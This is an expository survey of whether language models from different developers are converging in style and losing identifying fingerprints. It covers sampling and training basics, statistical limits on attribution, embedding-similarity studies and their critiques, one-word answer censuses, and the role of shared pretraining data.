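# Stylistic Convergence among Language Models and the Loss of Per-Model Fingerprints

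## What a model fingerprint is and what losing it would mean

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a large language model's outputs or internals that helps identify the model and that nobody put there deliberately. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, are neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. Fingerprints matter to anyone who needs to know where a text came from, which model a website uses, or whether one company built its model from another's.

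Models from different companies often give similar answers, and some researchers fear that this similarity will erase the models' fingerprints. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether leading models can recognise machine writing, states that attributing a text to its source model becomes much more difficult as styles converge. That may well be true, but two models can be very similar on average and still be easy to tell apart.

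### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that". A model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

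Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, nothing changes. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women". A temperature of 0.5 raises that ratio to 1.78, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 1.15. A related setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold a share p of the probability.

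Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The probabilities behind the draw stay the same as long as the model, its instructions and its settings do. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so a model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) formally defines a language model this way. A fingerprint is a feature of that distribution, such as a word, layout or opening that appears more often than it would in another model's writing. Any single text is only one draw, so it may not show the feature.

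### How training shapes the probabilities

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, while the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers inside the network) to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which continues text and tends to treat an instruction as more text to continue.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on example prompts paired with good answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or a judge model prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict people's rankings and then scores the language model's answers (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected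 answers, without a reward model.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to give a smaller, cheaper model much of a large model's ability. All of these procedures change the same probabilities, so any of them could in principle make two companies' models more alike or more different.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and attribution

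An idiolect is one person's distinct way of using language, and forensic linguists rely on it to attribute documents to authors. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist applies the idea to chatbots. When writing about diabetes, ChatGPT tends to use "glucose" and Gemini tends to use "sugar", though both models use both words. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls such patterns idiosyncrasies, and *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) calls them "natural fingerprints". A fingerprint can also be found in a model's weights, in the intermediate values it computes, or in its replies to unusual questions.

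A watermark, by contrast, is a signal that someone deliberately adds to generated text, usually by biasing the choice of tokens, and detects with a key or a known test. An implanted signature is a behaviour, such as a fixed reply to a secret question, that a developer trains into a model so that they can recognise the model or its descendants later.

The literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that one research group calls the secret-question technique "instructional fingerprinting" while another calls it "backdoor watermarking". They reserve "fingerprint" for intrinsic characteristics. Another survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), also uses the word for planted marks, which it calls "invasive" fingerprints. The distinction matters because an intrinsic fingerprint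 can be used on a text or model that nobody marked in advance, but the conclusions it supports are generally probabilistic, as Liu and colleagues stress.

Attribution means identifying the model, model family or lab that produced a text. An attribution can be right about the lab but wrong about the version. The task is closed-set when the investigator has a list of candidates that contains the true source. It is open-set when the source may be missing from the list, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer.

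### The three identification tasks

Sometimes an investigator has to work out which model wrote a text from the text alone. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) compares this position with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to work out which is the machine. Turing's interrogator could choose each question based on the last answer, but the reader of a submitted essay can't ask any questions. Schnell is writing about telling people from machines, but the same limitation applies to telling two models apart, and the task is harder still if somebody has edited or translated the text.

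A deployment is one running service, made up of a model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its settings, its tools and its operator. Many operators do not disclose which model they use, but an investigator can try to identify it by sending probes, which are queries chosen for that purpose. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives two reasons for doing this. An attacker who learns the model's identity can tailor attacks to its weaknesses, so an operator needs to know whether hiding the name offers any protection. A model's owner may also want to find out whether a service is breaking the licence, for instance by using the model commercially where the licence forbids it. Identification is difficult because system prompts, sampling settings and safety filters all alter the replies, so the same model can look like a different one in each service.

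*From a model to its ancestor.* Developers often start from somebody else's model and train it further, merge it with others or distil it. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes a recent case. On 2 September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3, calling it a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that its name and size, 428 billion parameters with 23 billion active at a time, matched those of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. The person who had announced the release then confirmed that HUMAIN had built its model on MiniMax's. When the Japanese company Rakuten released AI 3.0, developers found DeepSeek's name in the configuration file within hours.

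Neither case required a fingerprint, because the evidence was in plain view. Distillation may not leave such evidence, since the student model can have its own architecture and files. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for US claims of distillation against the Chinese lab Moonshot. Without a sound test of whether one model descends from another, such accusations are hard to prove or refute.

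### Why similar models can still be separable

Discussions of convergence tend to conflate three quantities. Intra-model repetition is how similar one model's answers are when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Inter-model similarity is how similar different models' answers are to the same prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) treated these two as halves of a single phenomenon in *Artificial Hivemind*, the starting point for much of the later debate. Separability is how reliably a test can tell two models' outputs apart, however similar they are on average.

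The usual measure of likeness is embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is close to 1 when the meanings are close. But a score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that homogeneity is comparative and needs a null, the value one would expect if the effect under study were absent. Two answers to a request for a metaphor about time already share a topic and a format, so they will look strikingly alike when the baseline is answers to unrelated prompts. A more demanding null uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

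Identifying a model depends on comparing how similar its answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of simulated customers, applies the same logic to personas. All the conversations share a customer-service tone, so every similarity is high, and a persona is distinguished by the gap between its similarity to its own conversations and its similarity to everyone else's. As an invented example, suppose that answers from each of two models score 0.85 among themselves and 0.80 across the two. The 0.80 alone would make the models look like near copies, but a test can use the 0.05 difference to tell them apart.

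Two models with identical habits would also show low similarity if both gave widely varied answers, even though no test could tell them apart. And if each model grows more repetitive, its answers cluster more tightly around its own habits, so a test may separate the two models more easily even as their average similarity rises.

The score may also miss differences in style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates what answers say from how they say it. Two models may give the same advice, one as a list under headings and the other in plain paragraphs. This difference may have little effect on an embedding model trained to match meanings, but it could be the best clue available to a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to identify the source).

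Separability has an exact limit, which Schnell derives for human and machine text and which holds for any two sources. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest average error that any test can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV).

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities for each possible text. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, in which case no test does better than a coin toss, and 1 only when no text could come from both sources. Between those values, even the best test has some error. This limit on accuracy is specific to the text observed, so it changes if an investigator collects more.

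### A worked example: one phrase, two models

Suppose Model A and Model B differ only in how often they use a certain phrase. Model A uses it in 30% of its answers and Model B in 60%. They would score as almost identical on most measures of similarity.

An investigator with only one answer can't reliably tell which model wrote it. The phrase's presence favours B by 60 to 30, or 2 to 1, and its absence favours A by 70 to 40, or 1.75 to 1. The total variation distance is 0.3, so even the best rule, which is to choose B if the phrase is present and A if it is absent, is wrong 35% of the time.

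To add up evidence from several answers, statisticians take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one model divided by its probability under the other. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. When A is the source, the expected evidence in A's favour from one answer is

0.30 × ln(0.30/0.60) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40) ≈ −0.21 + 0.39 ≈ 0.18 nats.

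This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It would move even odds only to about 1.2 to 1, but twenty independent answers supply about 3.7 nats, or odds of about 40 to 1 for A. Counting directly gives the same result, since A would typically use the phrase in 6 answers out of 20, and (1/2)⁶ × 1.75¹⁴ is about 40. The odds would vary by chance, from about 480 to 1 if the phrase appeared in only 4 answers to 3 to 1 if it appeared in 8. Over many such trials, the best rule errs about 8.5% of the time, down from 35% with a single answer.

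The 40 to 1 figure depends on conditions that real cases often fail to meet. The answers have to be independent, so one post copied twenty times counts as one answer. The investigator has to know how often each model uses the phrase under the conditions that produced the answers, since a system prompt that bans the phrase would make B look like A. The figure also has to be multiplied by the prior odds. If B produces forty times as much of the text in circulation as A does, the two models end up equally likely. Finally, the figure compares only A and B, and a third model that also uses the phrase 30% of the time would fit the evidence just as well as A.

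### What losing a fingerprint would mean

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version of this result for human and machine text, and the same mathematics applies to two models. If their distributions differ at all, enough independent samples will separate them, and the likelihood-ratio test is the best test to use. The paper's bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance between the distributions. In the phrase example, if B's rate fell from 60% to 33%, reaching the same odds of 40 to 1 would take nearly 1,800 answers instead of 20.

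A fingerprint disappears completely only when two models' output distributions are identical, which is unlikely for models that different companies trained separately. In practice, it disappears much sooner, when telling the models apart takes more evidence than an investigator can get.

That point differs from task to task. Someone with a single anonymous article cannot ask for more text, though a long article contains more choices of wording, and so more evidence, than one phrase. Someone querying a service can send more prompts, choosing those on which the candidate models differ most, until the operator's filters or the cost prevent it. If the question is whether one model descends from another, published weights may answer it even if the two write identically. When only behaviour is available, investigators treat similarity as a sign of descent. If unrelated models also become similar,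 that sign is no longer reliable, and a developer who copied nothing may look like one who did.

Different models' answers may therefore be growing more alike in their ideas, wording or layout, and each model's own answers may also be growing more like one another. These changes need not occur together, so asking whether models are converging is too coarse without asking which changes are occurring and which of the three identification tasks each one makes harder.

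## How alike different models' answers are, and whether they are growing more alike

Most of the evidence that models from different companies give similar answers comes from embedding similarity scores. These are simple to compute but easy to misread, so it helps to know how they are calculated before looking at the results.

### Computing embedding similarity

The vectors from an embedding model all have the same number of entries, 384 in one popular small model. To compare two texts with vectors x and y, a researcher multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

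cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖).

For the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), the products of matching entries add up to 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Many studies instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity.

To compare two models, researchers give both the same prompt several times, score the similarity of every pair that contains one answer from each, and average over the pairs and then over the prompts. With 50 answers per model, there are 2,500 pairs for each prompt. Averaging the same scores over pairs of answers from a single model measures intra-model repetition.

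Qiu and colleagues point out that the scale of similarity scores varies between embedding models, so a 0.8 from one may not mean the same as a 0.8 from another.

### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They filtered it down to about 26,000 open-ended requests, selected 100, and ran each one 50 times on more than 70 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Among the 25 models the paper covers in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Single models also repeated themselves, and in 79% of cases a model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8.

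Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". In another case two models returned the same nine-word motto, but this is weaker evidence because both were Qwen models from the same company.

For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers from the 25 models, took the 50 that were most similar to one another and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about 8, whereas it would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate cluster.

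### Choosing a fair baseline

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and found a median of about 0.11 for such pairs. The 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence looks extreme against this baseline, at the 99.95th percentile. But any group of writers, human or machine, would score above the baseline if they stayed on topic.

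For their stricter null, Schaeffer and colleagues needed pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found these pairs in two ways. First, they used a clustering algorithm to group the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings. Pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.723, and 32% exceeded 0.8. Because this method uses embeddings both to sort the answers and to score them, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and label each answer's main idea. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.703, and 20% exceeded 0.8.

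Two answers to the same question should therefore have a similarity of about 0.7 even if they share little else. Some of the original effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs under clustering and 3.1 times the rate under labelling. However, the 61.2% describes pairs of answers from the same model, so the remaining effect shows most clearly that individual models repeat themselves. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker, because the lowest cross-model average, 0.71, is no higher than one would expect from answers with different ideas.

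Schaeffer and colleagues also compared answers to unrelated prompts. The average similarity was 0.111 for two answers from the same model and 0.109 for two answers from different models, so any stylistic habits a model carries from one topic to another add almost nothing to the score. They may add more when the topic is the same, but nobody can settle that without comparable answers from people.

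The best-known figure in the original paper plots 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appear to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The plot compresses the embeddings into two dimensions, which captured only 25–41% of the variation in Schaeffer and colleagues' reproduction. They collected 750 new answers from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original paper's data, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

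The two-group description was therefore wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on a single idea than the picture suggested. Of the new answers built on a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The choice of time as the topic also favoured finding similar answers, since none of the eleven other topics the researchers tried, including love, travel and food, produced answers as similar within each model.

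The count of eight models per group of 50 answers also had no chance baseline for comparison. If the answers were thoroughly mixed, a random 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. This is mildly good news for attribution, because the most similar answers still come disproportionately from the same few models.

Jiang and colleagues concede part of this in the current text of *Artificial Hivemind*. They now call the unrelated-prompt figure a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. They describe the two groups as regions "in the 2D projection".

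The critics also questioned the original conclusion that only changes to training could restore variety. When they added instructions such as "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", the answers became more varied on most of their embedding measures, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The gain was clearest among each model's own answers and in the combined pool. The models' average positions in embedding space moved apart much less, and on one measure not at all. An operator's system prompt can change how repetitive a model looks without making it much more distinct from its competitors.

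### Comparisons with people

Whether models are unusually alike depends on how alike people are. Schaeffer and colleagues had no usable human data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions in their small pilot with crowd workers. Earlier work provides a partial human comparison, though on different tasks. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and a range of models, then computed the cosine distance between every two respondents' answers. Their main comparison used seven models from seven developers to keep closely related models from inflating the similarity.

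In the Alternate Uses Task, respondents list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork. The average distance was 0.459 between different models' answers and 0.738 between different people's. In Forward Flow, where respondents write a chain of words, each brought to mind by the previous one, the figures were 0.534 and 0.835. The gap was smaller in the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible (0.665 for models and 0.819 for people). Taken individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, and slightly more original on two of the three tests.

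Shared phrasing could have produced these results, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the Alternate Uses analysis with one-word answers only. The gap narrowed, with a distance of 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for humans. Separately, a system prompt that demanded bold answers and promised the model $200 for the top score raised the models' distance to 0.576, still well below the human figure. PNAS Nexus published a later version of the study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, in March 2026.

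In a side result of the same study, five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441 from one another, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models, a difference that is not statistically significant. The distance between whole answers may measure the range of ideas well, but it is a poor tool for attribution if it hardly changes when two models come from the same developer.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.

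The models agreed far more than word frequency alone would predict. Parikh calculated that if models drew from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the top answer would account for 12% of answers on average. It actually accounted for 63%. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The one-word limit did not create the agreement either, since oak also came first in 95% of replies when the models could answer at any length.

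For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded the first answers that people gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them, with the most common answer making up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's. The comparison is loose because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and because each model contributed eight answers while each person contributed one. When each model had a single vote, which was possible in 14 categories, the most common answer still took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's.

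Ketchup was the most common condiment, and 91% of the other answers were mustard. Parikh scores each model by surprisal, the average of −log₂(p), where p is the share of the other models' answers that match its own. A small correction keeps p above zero. An answer that matches half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that matches an eighth scores 3 bits. The models' scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

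Even one-word answers carry some trace of which model gave them. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight attempts, while the most common answers across models were cheddar and apple. Models from the same family also shared more rare answers than their general tendency to avoid the most common answer would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match on rare answers was a model from the same family, where about 43 would be expected without a family effect. The 96 one-word prompts were enough to show that families exist but too few to link two particular models. When Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs individually, none stood out.

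### Similar content, different form

To find out what the embedding score leaves out, Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings for each pair, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form. Two explanations of a "linear graph" had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. One answer was long, with headings and a list of applications, and the other was a few plain lines with a definition that contradicted its example.

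Across all the pairs, whole-answer embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, where 1 would be the same ordering and 0 no relation. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. The whole-answer score had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings for form, which is not statistically significant. Whether both answers used lists predicted the form ratings best. The annotators agreed much less on meaning than on form, so the exact figures for meaning are not very reliable. The finding that embedding similarity is only weakly related to layout is more reliable, since it also holds in 500 pairs that the researchers had not edited.

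They then compared 18 models on 25 measures, from embeddings and shared wording to headings, punctuation and stock phrases. Each model answered 279 prompts at least 30 times. For every measure, D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, and D_inter is the average distance between two different models' answers to the same prompt. D_random is the average distance between two answers picked at random across all prompts and models. The normalised similarity is

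N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

N is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer. For embeddings,

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905,

the highest value of the 25. The "opening template" measure records whether an answer begins with a stock phrase such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". For that measure,

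N = (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 / 0.289,

or 0.115 before rounding of the inputs. Only closing phrases such as "I hope this helps" scored lower.

The table shows selected results from Qiu and colleagues. The last column is the change in inter-model distance from 2024 to 2026 and covers 15 of the 18 models.

| Measure | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N | Change in D_inter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
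| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | +1.2% |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 | +8.0% (not significant) |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 | +85.1% |
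| Closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 | +169.0% |

For yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer uses a stock opening, the distance is how often two answers differ. Two answers from the same model differ on stock openings 6.8% of the time, and two from different models differ 32.4% of the time. A nearly fivefold gap like this makes models separable. For embeddings, the corresponding ratio is about 1.7.

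The choice of opening depends mostly on the model and only a little on the question. A randomly chosen answer usually comes from a different model, so it is about as far away as another model's answer to the same question, and N is close to 0 almost by construction. A low N means that the model matters more than the prompt, which is useful when looking for fingerprints, but it does not measure how much the models differ. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

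### Whether the similarity is growing

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Every model answered the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and an Alternate Uses Task with ten objects, once per prompt. The researchers listed the 27 months in which the models had come out and grouped them into nine successive bins of three release months each. Within each bin, they compared only models from different providers and calculated the average cosine distance for each pair over all prompts. Then they fitted a straight line,

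distance = α + β × bin + error,

where β is the average change from one bin to the next.

The slope was negative for both sets of prompts. On the Alternate Uses Task it was −0.01385 per bin, with distances falling from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended prompts it was −0.00167 per bin, with the distance falling only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. To check that the result was not due to providers with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the regression 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each bin. All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets. The decline looks reliable for these prompts, but it is small on ordinary requests.

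The cause is harder to establish, because a falling distance between models has two possible sources. If all vectors have length one, then for any two models

D_inter = average D_intra + ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two models' answer vectors for a prompt. In Qiu and colleagues' data, an inter-model distance of 0.176 consists of 0.101 from each model's own variation and only 0.075 from the difference between the models. Distances between models can therefore fall because their typical answers have moved closer together or because each model has become more repetitive. The first would make the models harder to tell apart by their embeddings, and the second would tend to make it easier. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model and prompt, so their data cannot separate the two.

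Qiu and colleagues measured intra-model and inter-model distance in five open-weight families (Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Ai2's OLMo, Z.ai's GLM and IBM's Granite), using one release of each per year from 2024 to 2026. Intra-model distance changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them, meaning the models had become more repetitive in those respects. Inter-model distance changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them, meaning the models had moved further apart. For the average frequency of the words used, for example, intra-model distance fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while inter-model distance rose from 0.138 to 0.183.

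Both studies find that embeddings of whole answers from different developers' models have become more similar, by 10% in Qiu and colleagues' data. Patel and colleagues used only this measure and reported growing similarity. Qiu and colleagues, who reported growing difference, also used other measures, with mixed results. Models now agree more often on whether to use a list, but their sentences match less well, their shared wording has shrunk slightly, and their vocabulary, openings and closings have moved much further apart. Newer models thus tend to give answers with similar content and layout, but differ more in how they begin, phrase and end them. Fingerprints therefore appear to be fading when measured by embeddings, even though greetings and sign-offs have become more distinctive.

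The evidence for this second trend is fairly limited. Five families make only ten pairs each year, so a change in how one developer's model signs off would shift four of them. The statistical tests account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of models. Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model offered it. Even the three commercial models in the 18-model comparison were low-cost versions. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis on the large models that most people use, which might behave differently.

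The One-Word Census includes leading commercial models and shows no common direction among them. Over successive releases, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models, but several of the fifth-generation models were less conventional. Across six major providers there was a weak overall trend towards conformity, but it was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared models of similar size. Of 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, so some of the apparent change between generations may be a change in how companies run their models.

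### A dense style among recent frontier models

Models that differ in their greetings and vocabulary may still build sentences in similar ways. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine recent models: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They compared the models' long chats, coding sessions and school essays with human text from film subtitles, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and student essays.

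All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need living ones, as in "this asymmetry bites". Most also strung more nouns together ("reader-patience budget") and placed grammatically linked words farther apart. Psycholinguists have found that such features slow readers down.

The researchers then translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the features became rarer, so the same content could have been expressed more plainly. Translation software favours common phrasing, so some decline would be likely with any unusual text. But text from the older and smaller Llama models changed little under the same treatment, which suggests that the software's preference doesn't fully explain the decline.

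Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training for mathematics, coding and reasoning, which rewards correct answers and favors brevity. As a first test, they trained a model with a penalty on length. It learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent constructions, and did the same with constructions that had not come up in training. This one small experiment cannot show that commercial models converged this way, but if the explanation holds for them, companies could arrive at a similar style because they train for the same tasks, without sharing data or copying one another.

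A habit that all recent models share can help distinguish machine text from human text but cannot identify the model. This habit of sentence style varies in strength between model families, though, and it can change quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, so a profile of Anthropic's sentence style based on Opus 5 would have been out of date one release later.

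## What shared pretraining data contributes

Companies train their models on much of the same text, with the same objective. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the public web the largest source of text for training language models. Developers get much of that text through Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages.

### How the training objective pulls models together

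At each position in the training text, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The average of this loss over the data is the cross-entropy. For a context c, let p(w | c) be the share of cases in which token w follows c in the data, and let q(w | c) be the model's probability for w. The average loss after that context is

−Σ p(w | c) × ln q(w | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

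The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the data are, and the model can't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal those in the data and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the data's probabilities exactly.

Suppose that "Time is a" continues with "river" in 60% of cases and "thief" in 40%. A model that gives "river" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.673 nats. The loss rises to 0.693 at a probability of 50% and to 0.984 at 90%.

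*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) states that models that fit the same data perfectly would all be the same. Each would also be as varied as the data, because the objective penalises a model for choosing "river" more often than the data does. Shared data can therefore explain why many models favour the same metaphor, but it cannot by itself explain why a river appears in more than 80% of their answers, unless human writers use it that often in the same context.

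No real model reaches the optimum, and models can grow less alike as they approach it. Fehlauer and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers repeated the training with different random seeds. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Between steps 16 and 256 of training, the runs quickly became more alike as they learned how frequent each word is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, while they were learning to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Loss fell throughout, so the models were fitting the data better even while they moved apart. At the end of training, the models agreed more on function words such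 as "the" and "she" than on nouns and verbs, and they agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training. The trend with size suggests that today's much larger models would agree more, but the experiment tested only far smaller ones.

### What keeps models apart

Developers mix their sources in different proportions and filter them differently, and this leaves traces in their models' writing. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish texts from three filtered web datasets. Given text generated by models that had each learned from a single dataset, the classifier could still recognise which dataset each model had learned from.

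In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase separated the effect of data from other causes. They first had six public base models of about 7 billion parameters continue the openings of a million web pages. A neural classifier correctly identified which model had written 85.0% of the texts. Sun and colleagues reached 87.3% with their own set of base models. Some of the clues seemed to come from data preparation. Sarashina2, for example, often wrote "XXXX", probably because personal information had been masked that way in its training data.

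The six models also differed in architecture and training settings, so the researchers trained their own models, all on the same 100 billion tokens, and varied one factor at a time. The table shows how often two classifiers identified the right model, one from word counts alone and the other from the full text.

| What differed | Chance | Word counts | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models, everything different | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
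| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Seed (initial weights and data order) | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Learning rate sets how much each update changes the weights, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Every factor left a detectable difference. Data order affected word frequencies more than the initial weights did. When the researchers continued training to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in data order or only in initial weights became harder to tell apart, consistent with the slow reconvergence in Pythia.

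A seed fingerprint exists, but it is of little use for identifying which model wrote a single text. If the classifier's errors were spread evenly over the wrong models, 39.9% accuracy would provide about 0.03 nats of evidence per text for one candidate over another. Reaching odds of 40 to 1 would require about 130 independent texts, compared with two for the six public models.

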